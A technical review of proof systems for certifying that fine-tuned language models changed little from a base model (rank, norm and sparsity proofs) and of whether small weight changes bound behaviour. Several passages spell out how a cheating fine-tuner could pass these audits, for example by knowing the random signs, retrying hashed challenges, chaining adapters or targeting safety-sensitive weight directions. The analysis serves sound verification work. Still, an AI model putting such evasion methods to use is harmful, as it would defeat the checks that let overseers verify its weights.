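The integer encoding can cause the same problem even without bfloat16. If the developer scales and rounds W0 and W* separately, the difference between the two integer matrices contains rounding errors.

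One remedy is for the developer to commit to B and A and run them alongside the base, without ever merging them. The commitments in step 2 then define the update by themselves, so the test at a random point is unnecessary and the developer commits to far fewer numbers. However, the model runs slightly slower.

A developer who wants a merged model can commit to the unrounded sum. If B and A each hold integers scaled by 2¹⁶, their product has a scale of 2³², so the base weights must also be scaled by 2³². The field is easily large enough for these values. The sum is then exact in the integers and the difference has rank at most 8, so the protocol works as intended.

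The GPU will probably run a rounded copy, which the proof doesn't cover. The company could serve the integer model instead, but how closely that matches the original depends on the conversion. Sun, Li and Zhang found almost no loss for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, whose perplexity rose from 7.036 to 7.049. Lim and Yong's first integer version of a small model produced nonsense because it kept too few digits in the intermediate results. After they fixed this, the integer and floating-point versions agreed on the most likely next token at about 85 percent of positions.

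The other option is to commit to the rounded weights and prove the weaker statement that the update equals a low-rank matrix plus a small remainder. The fine-tuner runs the rank protocol on the low-rank part and adds a proof that the remainder's norm is within a limit. This fits the way people store models, but the limit has to be large. If every weight in a 4096 by 4096 matrix is near 0.02, rounding can move each one by up to 0.00006, so the remainder can have a Frobenius norm of up to 0.25. An adapter that changes every weight by 0.00003 has a norm of only 0.12. A limit that allows for rounding would therefore also allow an arbitrary full-rank update with twice the adapter's norm. For small updates, the proof mainly limits the norm of the update, and the rank limit adds very little.

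The fine-tuner can remove that slack by proving that each stored weight is the correctly rounded value of W0 + BA. The rounding rule then fixes the remainder, so a cheater can gain nothing from it. This takes one range check per weight, or 16.8 million for each large matrix, and loses much of the computational savings that made a rank proof attractive. Liao and colleagues already use this technique to check rounding remainders in their training proof. For a developer who can accept the slower model, keeping the adapter separate is much simpler.

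### Ranks add up

When each approved model becomes the base for the next, the rank of the total update can be lower than the sum of the separate ranks. It is zero, for example, if a second update exactly reverses the first. But the column or row spaces of adapters from separate training runs will rarely overlap, so a verifier should expect the ranks to add in full. Since 4096 is 512 times 8, a chain of 512 rank-8 updates can turn one 4096 by 4096 matrix into any other, and the 512 valid proofs together would not rule out any final matrix.

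Measuring every version against the original base prevents this, but it also makes the limit harder for honest developers to meet. Suppose a company trains a new rank-8 adapter each month on top of the previous month's model. The total update exceeds a rank-8 limit in the second month and can reach rank 96 after a year. The company could still prove a limit of 96, but the proofs would be about twelve times as large. Or it could stay at rank 8 by training each month's adapter from the original base, if the adapter has enough capacity to relearn everything from the earlier months.

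Rank limits also add up within a single matrix. Shang and Chen note that a policy can set its limit per attention head, applying it separately to each vertical strip of the matrix. GPT-2 has twelve heads in each layer, so a limit of 8 per head allows the whole matrix a rank of up to 96.

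## Proving that an update is small or sparse

A rank limit doesn't restrict the size of an update, so a verifier who wants evidence that a model has barely changed also needs a limit on the update's norm. A norm limit is harder to prove because it is an inequality about a sum of squares, and proof systems that work over finite fields handle equations more easily than inequalities.

### Squaring every entry

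The direct way to prove that an update is small is to commit to each entry and its square, then prove that the squares add up to less than the square of the limit. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and each sends its update to a central server. Encryption hides individual updates from the server, so a hostile device could send an enormous one and dominate the average. RoFL therefore requires each device to prove that the norm of its hidden update is within a limit, which is nearly the same task as proving this for a fine-tuned model.

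When squares are added in a finite field, the sum can wrap around and make a large update look small. In the field of 101 elements, an update with entries 10 and 1 has squares 100 and 1, which add up to 101. That equals zero in this field, so the update would pass as no change. Lycklama and colleagues prevent this with a range proof on every entry, which shows that the entry is too small for the sum to wrap around.

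Those range proofs account for most of the overhead. For an update of 262,000 weights, a device with 16 virtual processors took 157 seconds to produce the proof and sent 75 megabytes. The server took 19 to 20 seconds to check it. All three figures grow in proportion to the number of weights. A single 4096 by 4096 matrix has 64 times as many weights, so its proof would take about 2.8 hours to produce and require sending 4.8 gigabytes. A proof for a 7-billion-weight model would take about seven weeks on the same machine.

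RoFL has a much faster option for a different limit, on the largest single entry. After the device commits to its update, the server requests range proofs for a random sample of entries. This cut the proving time from 154 seconds to 9. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5 percent of its entries. A sample of about 3,700 entries would then miss every violation only once in 100 million tries. But a device that broke the limit in just ten of its 262,000 entries would go undetected about 87 percent of the time. Sampling doesn't work for the Frobenius norm, because a single unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

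### Measuring size with random signs

Shang and Chen use random projections to avoid the work on individual entries. The verifier draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every entry of the update. The projection is a single number, the sum of the entries after each is multiplied by its sign.

For the update from the background section with 3 and 4 on its diagonal, the four possible choices of sign for those entries give projections of 7, −1, 1 and −7. Their squares are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, the square of the update's Frobenius norm. The average equals the squared norm for any update, because squaring a projection gives the sum of the squared entries plus products of different entries, and those products average to zero over the random signs.

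For a norm limit ε, the protocol has four steps:

1. The provider and the fine-tuner commit to the base and fine-tuned weights.
2. The verifier draws m random sign vectors.
3. The fine-tuner computes the m projections of the update, commits to each one, and proves that it matches the committed weights.
4. The fine-tuner proves that every projection lies between −τ and τ.

The threshold is τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), where δ is an upper limit on the chance that an honest update fails. With m = 40 projections and δ = 0.005, τ is about 4.4ε.

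The verifier must keep the signs secret until the fine-tuner has committed, yet Shang and Chen list the sign vectors among the protocol's public parameters. One of their optimisations also computes the base model's projections in advance, which is possible only if the signs are already fixed. A fine-tuner who knew the signs could easily defeat the test. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, about 128 pairs of entries would have matching signs in all 40 vectors, and adding a million to one entry in such a pair while subtracting a million from the other would leave every projection unchanged. Deriving the signs from a hash of the commitments, as in the rank proof, prevents this.

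One version of the paper also states the guarantee for the wrong norm. It defines the limit with the spectral norm, which measures how far a matrix can stretch a vector. A projection can't measure this because it depends only on the list of entries, not on how they are arranged in the matrix. For example, a 4096 by 4096 update with 1 in every diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere has a spectral norm of 1, so it satisfies a spectral limit of 1. But its Frobenius norm is 64, so its projections are typically around 64 in size, and the verifier would almost certainly reject it for exceeding 4.4. A Frobenius limit implies the same spectral limit, since the spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, but a verifier can't use this test to allow every update of spectral norm 1.

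### How large an update can pass

The soundness proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality. For an update of Frobenius norm F, the probability that a projection exceeds t in size is at most 2 exp(−t²/2F²). This bound can show that honest updates rarely fail. Catching a cheat requires a guarantee that an oversized update will produce a large projection reasonably often. Shang and Chen cite the same inequality for this, but an upper bound on a probability can't show that the probability is high.

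The true detection rate can be estimated from the published formula. When an update changes many entries by similar amounts, its projections closely follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the Frobenius norm. If the norm is 1.5ε, the 4.4ε threshold is 2.93 standard deviations from zero, and about 0.34 percent of projections cross it. The chance that at least one of 40 projections crosses it, and so the detection rate, is about 13 percent.

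Shang and Chen nevertheless report that their verifier rejects any update more than 10 percent over the limit, with a chance of error below 2⁻³⁰. The formula doesn't support this claim. Setting δ to 2⁻³⁰ raises the threshold to about 7.1ε, and an update of norm 1.1ε would exceed that on at least one of 40 projections only about four times in a billion. More projections barely help, because the threshold rises with their number. Reliably catching a 10 percent excess would take more than 10⁴⁴ projections.

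Concentrated updates are even more likely to pass the test. If only one entry changes, every projection equals that change or its negative, so a fine-tuner could change one weight by 4.3ε and pass every time.

The paper's rule for choosing the number of projections, m, has a separate fault, which is that the result depends on the units of the weights. The rule makes m proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the limit on the size of the update. With δ = 0.005 and a constant of 1, it gives about 2,100 projections for a limit of 0.05 and less than one for a limit of 3.0. Multiplying every weight by 10,000 to turn it into an integer would cut m by a factor of 100 million, although the model and the policy would be the same. The usual results on random projections also contain a term like 1/ε², but there ε is the relative error the user will tolerate, which has no units. Shang and Chen may have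 confused the two meanings of ε.

### Averaging the squares

The protocol needs only a small change to work properly. The fine-tuner should prove a limit on the average of the squared projections instead of on each one. The average estimates the squared norm directly, and its error shrinks as the number of projections grows.

Suppose the verifier uses 256 projections and accepts if their average square is at most 1.3ε². The table compares this test with the published one, which uses 40 projections. The calculations again assume that the projections are normally distributed.

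| Frobenius norm of the update | Chance of rejection, published test | Chance of rejection, averaged squares |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1.2ε | 1% | 87% |
| 1.5ε | 13% | over 99.9999% |
| 2ε | 68% | over 99.9999% |
| 3ε | 99.8% | over 99.9999% |

Averaging also works when the fine-tuner changes a single weight. Every squared projection then equals the update's squared norm, so the verifier rejects any such change larger than 1.14ε.

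*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had already used this repair in RiseFL, a system for federated learning. Each device commits to its update, the server announces a random seed, and both sides expand the seed into random vectors with normally distributed entries. The device then proves that the sum of the squared projections of its update onto these vectors is below a cutoff taken from the chi-square distribution, which such sums follow. It also proves that each projection is small enough to square without wrapping around.

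Zhu and colleagues set the cutoff so that an honest device fails with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. As a result, some oversized updates also pass. With 1,000 projections, an update 1.2 times the limit will very probably pass, while one 1.4 times the limit will almost always fail.

A check that almost always catches oversized updates is good enough when a live server picks the seed, because a cheating device gets one attempt per round. But a fine-tuner that derives the random vectors by hashing its own commitments can keep retrying until an oversized update passes, as with the rank proof. By the same chi-square calculation, an update 1.4 times the limit passes about once in a thousand attempts. The chance of passing doesn't fall to 2⁻¹²⁸ until the update is about 1.8 times the limit, so a verifier who receives a non-interactive proof of this kind should assume that the norm could be 1.8ε.

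RiseFL is much faster for the device than RoFL and ACORN, which use exact proofs. On one thread of a laptop processor, Zhu and colleagues measured 9.3 seconds for RiseFL on an update of 100,000 weights, compared with 261 seconds for ACORN and 502 seconds for RoFL. At a million weights, ACORN and RoFL ran out of memory, while RiseFL took 79 seconds, including 48 to commit to the weights. At that rate, a 4096 by 4096 matrix would take about 22 minutes.

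### Norm proofs from lattice cryptography

Lattice cryptography is a family of methods that should withstand quantum computers. Its security depends on secret vectors being short, so its designers have needed norm proofs for years. *Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Applications*, by Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Plançon, describes an earlier technique that limits a vector's largest entry by proving an equation instead of an inequality. If m is a whole number and (m − 1) × m × (m + 1) = 0, then m must be −1, 0 or 1. The paper's own protocol reduced the proof for a standard test problem to 14 kilobytes, from 3.8 megabytes five years earlier. But the size of such proofs grows in proportion to the number of entries in the vector, which makes them impractical for a model with billions of weights.

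Lattice cryptographers also use random projections for long vectors. Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky analysed them for a scheme in which a dealer splits a secret among a committee and anyone can verify that the shares are valid. Projecting the vectors first left fewer entries for the computationally demanding part of the proof to cover. The researchers tested the scheme with 1,000 parties.

*LaBRADOR*, by Beullens and Seiler, gives a version with a precise guarantee. The verifier draws 256 random vectors whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For a vector of norm F, the list of 256 projections has a typical norm of √128 × F, because the zeros halve the average squared projection. The list's norm falls below √30 × F only with negligible probability, roughly 2⁻¹³⁰ by a Gaussian estimate. It is below √128 × F about half the time, so an honest prover who has to meet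 that bound may need a few attempts. Since √128/√30 is about 2.07, a prover whose vector has norm ε can convince the verifier that the norm is at most about 2.07ε.

Including zeros in the random vectors matters when the arithmetic takes place in a finite field. In the field of 101 elements, one half is 51, because 51 + 51 = 102, which equals 1 in the field. If an update has two entries of 51 and the random vectors contain only +1 and −1, its projections can only be 1, 0 or −1, so the update appears small. No sensible model contains such weights, but the proof would still certify a false claim. If each entry of the random vectors is zero half the time, half of the projections include exactly one of the two 51s and equal 51 or −51, which reveals that the update is large. The repaired test should therefore use vectors with these zeros and halve its threshold to match.

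LaBRADOR's proofs are only 58 kilobytes for a system of about a million constraints. However, Beullens and Seiler leave zero knowledge out of their design, and the prover sends its 256 projections openly. They say a simple extra layer can mask the secret data first. The verifier's work also grows linearly with the vector's length.

### What the verifier has to compute

Shang and Chen say that checking a norm proof takes about 14 milliseconds regardless of matrix size, because no step goes through the matrix entry by entry. But their verifier starts by reconstructing the sign vectors, each of which has one sign for every matrix entry. With 40 projections, that is 671 million signs for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and 280 billion signs, or 35 gigabytes of random bits, for 7 billion weights. The verifier has to use all of them, because the statement that a projection is correct depends on every sign.

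In RiseFL's measurements, the server took 73 seconds to prepare the random vectors for 100,000 weights and 653 seconds for a million, with 1,000 projections. The server can reuse the result for every device in the round, but an auditor checking a single fine-tuned model would have to do all of this work for one proof.

One possible way to reduce the number of signs is to draw one for each row and one for each column, then give each entry the product of its row's and column's signs. A 4096 by 4096 matrix then needs 8,192 signs per projection instead of 16.8 million. The average squared projection is still the squared Frobenius norm, but individual results vary more. In the worst case, a rank-1 update, the verifier needs about four times as many projections for the same accuracy. Auditors could also keep a separate sign for every weight, since generating and adding up signs takes far less computation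 per weight than committing to the weights.

The proof's tolerance adds to any slack in the limit itself. Shang and Chen advise measuring the norms of some legitimate fine-tuning runs and setting the limit, ε, at two to three times the typical norm. If the limit is three times the typical norm, an update with four and a half times the typical norm passes the published test 87 percent of the time. The averaged version of the test would catch that update, but an update with three times the typical norm is within the limit and passes either test.

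### Counting changed entries

A sparsity limit is easier to prove than a norm limit, because "this entry didn't change" is an equation. In Shang and Chen's protocol, the fine-tuner commits to a declared update and to a list u with a 1 for each changed entry and a 0 for each unchanged one. The fine-tuner then proves that the 1s add up to no more than the limit k, and that the declared update is zero wherever u is zero. The fine-tuner must also prove that the declared update is the real one.

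That last step uses random multipliers from the whole field, one for each entry. The verifier checks that the declared update and the difference between the two committed models have the same total after each entry is multiplied by its multiplier. Suppose the real update is (0, 5, 0, 7) and k is 1, so the fine-tuner declares only the 5. The two totals then differ by 7 times the fourth multiplier. In the field of 101 elements, this is zero only if that multiplier is zero, which has a 1 in 101 chance. In a field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements, a false declaration has essentially no chance of passing.

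The fine-tuner must prove that every entry of u is 0 or 1, a condition missing from the list of proved properties in the protocol's description. Without it, a cheater could fill half of u with 1s and half with −1s, which sum to zero, and change every weight in the model. The random multipliers create the same work for the verifier as the random signs do. The protocol can avoid this work by using the powers of a single random number as the multipliers, as in the polynomial check on two lists described earlier, and the chance of error remains negligible. The norm test can't use this method because it needs multipliers that are small and nearly independent.

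With a limit of 100 changed entries, each sparse proof is 3 to 5 kilobytes and takes about 9 milliseconds to check. Both figures depend on this limit, so the method suits edits to a few hundred weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more. Reinforcement learning can leave most stored weights unchanged, but it may still change hundreds of millions of entries in a model with 7 billion weights.

A sparsity limit makes the size of an update easier to prove, although it doesn't restrict that size. If only 200 entries have changed, the fine-tuner can square each change and prove the exact norm, with no projections and no tolerance. At RoFL's speed of about 0.6 milliseconds per entry, this would take a fraction of a second. A developer who has committed to a LoRA adapter can similarly prove the norm of BA with the trace formula. For a rank-8 update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the formula uses only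 the 65,536 numbers in B and A. Random projections are most useful for updates that are neither sparse nor low-rank, such as those from full fine-tuning.

### Do short proofs need structure?

Shang and Chen claim to prove that, without the structure that norm, rank or sparsity limits provide, a proof must be about as long as the model itself. The claim applies to proofs that stay sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. Their example of an unstructured class is the set of all updates that change at most a fraction α of the entries.

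The argument borrows a problem from communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must tell each other to compute something together. Alice and Bob each hold a list of n bits. The lists differ either in at most a fraction α of their positions or in at least a fraction 3α. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then say which case holds. Shang and Chen state that the message must be proportional to n in length. They then argue that a short proof about two models would give Alice and Bob a short message, contradicting this requirement.

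But neither player can carry out their part of the reduction, because Bob needs both lists to compute the proof, Alice needs both to check it, and each has only one.

The stated communication bound is also false for a fixed α. Suppose α is 10 percent, and Alice and Bob agree on 100 random positions. Alice sends her bits at those positions and Bob counts the mismatches. He should expect at most 10 in one case and at least 30 in the other. If he uses 20 as the cutoff, he is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. A hundred bits are enough however long the lists are. A bound proportional to n does hold when the gap between the two cases is only about √n positions.

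The theorem fails in the paper's own setting, where the verifier sees both sets of weights. The verifier can count the changed entries and accept or reject without receiving anything from the prover, so a proof of length zero is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. This access makes the proof unnecessary, although Shang and Chen say that it only strengthens the result. The example also isn't really unstructured, since it limits the number of changed entries, which is exactly what the sparse protocol proves.

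If the verifier has only short commitments, soundness fails against a prover with unlimited computing power, however long the proof is. Many models share any given 32-byte commitment, so such a prover could find another model that fits and open the commitment to that one. Against provers with realistic computing power, general-purpose systems can give short proofs about any property that a computer can check efficiently, as Shang and Chen acknowledge.

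They compare their certificate for a 7-billion-weight model, which takes up 3.8 megabytes, with a generic proof that they put at over a gigabyte. Proof size is an odd basis for this comparison, because Groth16, a widely used general-purpose system, produces proofs of about 200 bytes for statements of any size. Its main drawback is the time it takes to create them. When Lycklama and colleagues used Groth16 to prove a limit on each entry of an update with 8,192 weights, it took 208 or 610 seconds, depending on the encryption, plus about as long for a one-off setup. Their specialised range proofs took 5.5 seconds. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, Groth16 would need between 5 and 14 days for one 4096 by 4096 matrix, though much of that would be spent proving that the encryption was correct, which a fine-tuning proof might not need. Using structure is still worthwhile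 because it makes proofs faster to produce.

### Trials on complete models

Shang and Chen tested their proofs on a language model with 7 billion weights, an image classifier called ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Producing the proofs took 8.2 minutes for the language model, 12 seconds for ResNet-50 and 0.8 seconds for the small network. Checking the language model's certificate took 310 milliseconds.

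The checking time of 310 milliseconds is hard to reconcile with the others. The certificate combines thousands of separate proofs, and even the fastest kind takes 5 milliseconds to check. At that speed, only 62 could be checked in 310 milliseconds. Checking proofs in batches saves time, but Shang and Chen report a total speedup of about eightfold from their optimisations, and checking even a thousand proofs in that time would require a 16-fold speedup. It also leaves very little time for generating the random signs that norm proofs require.

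One of the trials used full fine-tuning with a norm limit of 0.05. If that limit applies to the Frobenius norm of each matrix, it is very strict. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, it allows a typical change of about 0.000012 per weight, which is too small for bfloat16 to represent for a weight near 0.02. A developer who stored the model in that format could change only about 1 percent of such weights, each by the smallest possible step, before reaching the limit. Commitments to the 2,100 projections calculated earlier for this limit would take up about 67 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, but the published norm proofs take up only 20 to 40 kilobytes per layer, so the trials probably used fewer projections.

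In another trial, Shang and Chen used a soft prompt, which meant training 20 extra word vectors and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If each vector has 4,096 entries, the sparsity limit must allow 81,920 changes, about 800 times the limit of 100 for which they give proof sizes. If proof size grew in proportion, the proof would be 2.5 to 4 megabytes, about as large as the certificate for the whole language model. Counting changed rows instead of changed entries avoids this, because the limit is then only 20, one per vector.

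The test cases also included models with planted backdoors, but Shang and Chen give detection rates only for updates that broke a declared limit.

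## Does a small change in weights mean a small change in behaviour?

A verifier who accepts a norm proof knows that an update is small. Getting from there to a conclusion about refusals, or any other conduct, takes an argument along these lines:

1. The update has norm at most ε.
2. An update changes the model's outputs by at most L times its norm, for some known number L.
3. A change in outputs below some margin m doesn't alter the model's conduct.
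4. Therefore, if Lε is less than m, the fine-tuned model behaves as the base model did.

The argument is valid, and a norm proof can establish its first premise, up to the proof's tolerance. Applying the argument also requires usable values for L, a Lipschitz constant, and for m.

The second premise of this argument needs a bound on the update's norm, and a rank limit doesn't provide one, because even a rank-1 update can have any norm. Adding a rank limit to a norm limit doesn't help either, because for the same Frobenius norm, a low-rank update concentrates its effect in fewer directions. For example, suppose an update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix has Frobenius norm 1. If it acts equally in all directions, it maps every vector of length 1 to a vector of length 1/64. If its rank is at most 8, it maps some vector of length 1 to a vector of length at least 1/√8, or about 0.35.

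### How much a network can amplify an update

The simplest case is a feed-forward network, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and replaces negative results with zero. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a bound for such networks. Let the network have d layers with matrices W₁ to W_d, let the updates be U₁ to U_d, and let the inputs have norm at most B. The output then changes by at most

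e × B × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) × (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖)

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm and e is about 2.718. The bound requires each ‖Uᵢ‖ to be at most ‖Wᵢ‖/d.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose only layer i changes. The earlier layers stretch the input by at most the product of their norms. The update turns the result into an error of at most ‖Uᵢ‖ times its size, and the later layers stretch that error by at most the product of their own norms. Adding up these errors across layers gives everything in the formula except the factor e, which allows for the other layers having changed too.

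A network with 32 layers of spectral norm 2, inputs of norm 1 and an update of spectral norm 0.01 to every layer meets the condition, since 0.01 is less than 2/32. The product of the norms is 2³², about 4.3 billion, and the sum is 32 × 0.005 = 0.16. The bound is therefore 2.718 × 4.3 billion × 0.16, or about 1.9 billion. A language model's scores for the next word typically differ by a few units or tens of units, so this bound is useless. To bring it down to 1, each layer's update would need a norm of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Changing one weight near 0.02 by the smallest step that bfloat16 allows is an update about 20 million times larger than that.

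No bound that uses only these norms could be much lower than the formula's. If every layer doubles its input, the output is 4.3 billion, and raising each factor from 2 to 2.01 adds about 740 million. The outputs of real networks change less because their signals don't line up with the most-stretched direction in every layer, but the norms alone aren't enough to prove that.

Smaller norms don't make the bound useful. If every layer has spectral norm 1, the bound falls to 0.87, but the outputs then have norm at most 1, so a change of 0.87 could still reverse most decisions. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) also describes other bounds of this type as pessimistic. It instead gives a formula for the smallest weight change that can alter a prediction, but that formula also contains a Lipschitz constant for the weights.

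### Attention has no fixed limit

Language models also contain attention layers, in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, which means a small change in its input can change its output by any amount. This matters for weight updates because changing an early layer's weights changes the inputs to every later layer.

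A toy case shows how a small change can have a large effect. Three positions hold the numbers x, s and −s, and the first position averages all three, weighting each number in proportion to e raised to x times that number. When x is 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. If s is 10, changing x to 0.01 moves the average to 0.67. If s is 100, the same change moves it to about 57. The sensitivity grows with the square of s, and s has no upper limit.

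In practice s does have a limit. Kim and colleagues note that attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real model has only finitely many possible inputs, so they are bounded. Every real model therefore has some value of L. But the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), and finding the exact constant is computationally intractable even for networks without attention.

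In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models with a small provable constant by limiting the weight matrices throughout training and modifying the architecture to make a bound possible. Their constants describe sensitivity to inputs, but sensitivity to an early layer's weights depends on how strongly later layers react to their inputs. A model with 145 million weights and a constant below 10 predicted 21 percent of next tokens (words or word fragments) correctly, against 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. When they loosened the limits enough to match the ordinary model, the provable constant rose to 10²⁶⁴.

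The 10²⁶⁴ bound is a poor guide to how the model behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest internal value was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480. So the model may well be stable, but multiplying layer norms can't prove it.

### When a change in outputs changes conduct

The third premise also has problems. If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, and the top two scores are 5 and 3, no change of less than 1 in each score can alter the choice, but if the scores are 5 and 4.99, a very small change can. An answer involves hundreds of these choices, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so an early switch from "I can't" to "Sure" can change the rest of the answer. Ruling out every such switch would require knowing the smallest gap between the top two scores across every step of every possible prompt, which nobody can measure.

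Most deployed models sample each token at random in proportion to its probability, so there is no margin within which a small change in probabilities leaves behaviour unchanged. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of each token in a 500-token answer by 0.01. The total rises by 5, which makes the answer e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. A harmful answer that used to appear once in a million attempts would now appear about once in 6,700.

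In another respect, the premise is too strict, because answers with different wording can amount to the same behaviour. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights, and asked nine noisy copies for help hacking a government database. All nine refused, in different words. A useful margin would have to measure what an answer does, and no simple formula connects that to the scores of individual tokens.

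The conclusion also assumes that both models run with the same settings. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched off and on, which changes no weights. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, the share of unsafe final answers to harmful requests rose from 31.7 to 40.8 percent. In the 8-billion-weight model, the difference was only 1.7 percentage points. A model's behaviour can therefore change even when its weights do not, if the developer changes the settings.

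### Random directions and chosen directions

Since theory gives no usable L, the alternative is to change the weights and measure how behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues did this with several instruction-tuned models, testing them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. They first moved each model in random directions by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight.

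Small amounts of noise had no effect on the scores. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score until the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, and its mathematics and general knowledge scores didn't change up to 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003, then to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the region where scores stay flat a basin. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, while the basin of the 32-billion-weight version was nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B.

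The landscape looks flat partly because each answer is scored as right or wrong, which hides small losses of confidence. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihoods instead, the landscape was smooth, with no flat floor. The paper is also inconsistent about noise levels. It gives levels of 0.01 and 0.03 for its statistical tests, but the model would break down at those levels according to the main results, so they are probably 0.001 and 0.003 with a misplaced decimal point. The noise level in the hacking example, also given as 0.01, may contain the same error.

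They then searched for the most damaging direction and moved the models along it by the same distances. The smallest step they tried removed every capability they tested.

Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the directions of three fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B and stretched each to the same lengths as the noise. The direction of an official update for handling longer texts behaved much like random noise. The direction of a run on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, had a narrower and sharper basin. The direction of a ten-step run on harmful examples quickly destroyed the safety score but left general knowledge, mathematics and coding intact, so a verifier who tested only general abilities would have missed the damage.

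Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* why random directions are so harmless. Near the original weights, the damage from an update depends on the curvature along its direction, meaning how steeply performance falls. They assume that a few directions have high curvature and most have almost none. A random update spreads over all n directions, so its expected damage depends on the average curvature, which is tiny.

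Suppose only 1,000 of the 7 billion directions in weight space affect a model's behaviour. A random update of norm 251 would then move the weights only about 0.09 within those 1,000 directions. A fine-tuner who knew the directions could move the weights just as far within them using an update of norm 0.09, about 2,600 times smaller.

Honest fine-tuners can also move the weights in the sensitive directions by accident. Springer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an update that starts out avoiding those directions can turn towards them as training continues. Early in training, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A norm limit could help by stopping an honest run early, but it does much less against someone who targets the sensitive directions from the first step.

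### A guarantee for models served with noise

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that needs no Lipschitz constant for the original model. It adapts randomized smoothing, a method for protecting classifiers against doctored inputs. The company adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight when it runs the model. Let p be the base model's average score under this noise, on any test with scores between 0 and 1. After an update Δ, the noisy model's average score is at least

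Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, and ‖Δ‖ is the Frobenius norm over the whole model.

The guarantee works because the noise makes the two models hard to tell apart. The noisy versions of the base model form a cloud around W0, and those of the fine-tuned model form a cloud of the same shape around W*. If the distance between W0 and W* is much smaller than σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so no test can give them very different average scores, whatever the architecture. Smoothing gives the original argument an L of 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 133 when σ is 0.003.

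133 is still too large. For the safety test on Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues take σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guaranteed score is then 0.83 for an update of norm 0.001, 0.73 for norm 0.002, and 0.5 for norm 0.0038. At norm 0.01, which they list as the edge of the "guaranteed region", it is only 0.02.

The noise has a norm of about 260 (Chen and colleagues get 251 from a slightly lower count of the weights). So the model tolerates a random change of norm 260, yet the theorem gives no useful guarantee against a chosen change of norm 0.01. This is because the noise has 7.6 billion components, one for each weight, but only the component along the update's direction helps to hide the update, and that component is typically about 0.003.

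No proof can close the gap without using more information about the model, because the formula already gives the exact answer for some scores. One example is a score that depends only on how far the weights have moved along Δ and drops from 1 to 0 past some threshold.

An update of norm 0.0038 could change about 1,000 of a model's 7.6 billion weights by the smallest step in bfloat16, if those weights are near 0.02. Even the 0.05 limit in one of Shang and Chen's trials is 13 times larger, and their limits apply to each matrix separately, so the total change can be larger still.

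One advantage of the theorem for safety is that it applies to each prompt separately, including prompts that nobody has tested. It would therefore cover a prompt containing a secret trigger, as long as the noisy base model behaves well on that prompt.

But the guarantee applies to an average over many draws of the noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that one draw is enough in practice, and they cite a theorem to limit the variation between draws. That theorem requires the original score to have a Lipschitz constant, and a right-or-wrong score has none because it jumps between two values. A company that wanted the guarantee would have to draw fresh noise for each answer, and its model would be somewhat worse at coding.

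### How far real fine-tuning moves a model

Chen and colleagues measured the norms of several real updates. The last column of the table shows each norm divided by 0.0038, the norm at which the guaranteed safety score falls to one half.

| Update to Qwen2.5-7B | Norm | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps on harmful examples | 0.071 | about 18 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
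| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
| Difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions | 26 | 6,800 |
| Official update for longer texts | 152 | 40,000 |

None of these updates comes close to the guaranteed region. All five are smaller than the random noise the model tolerates. Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but their data include an exception, a DeepSeek model built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose update has a norm of 359.

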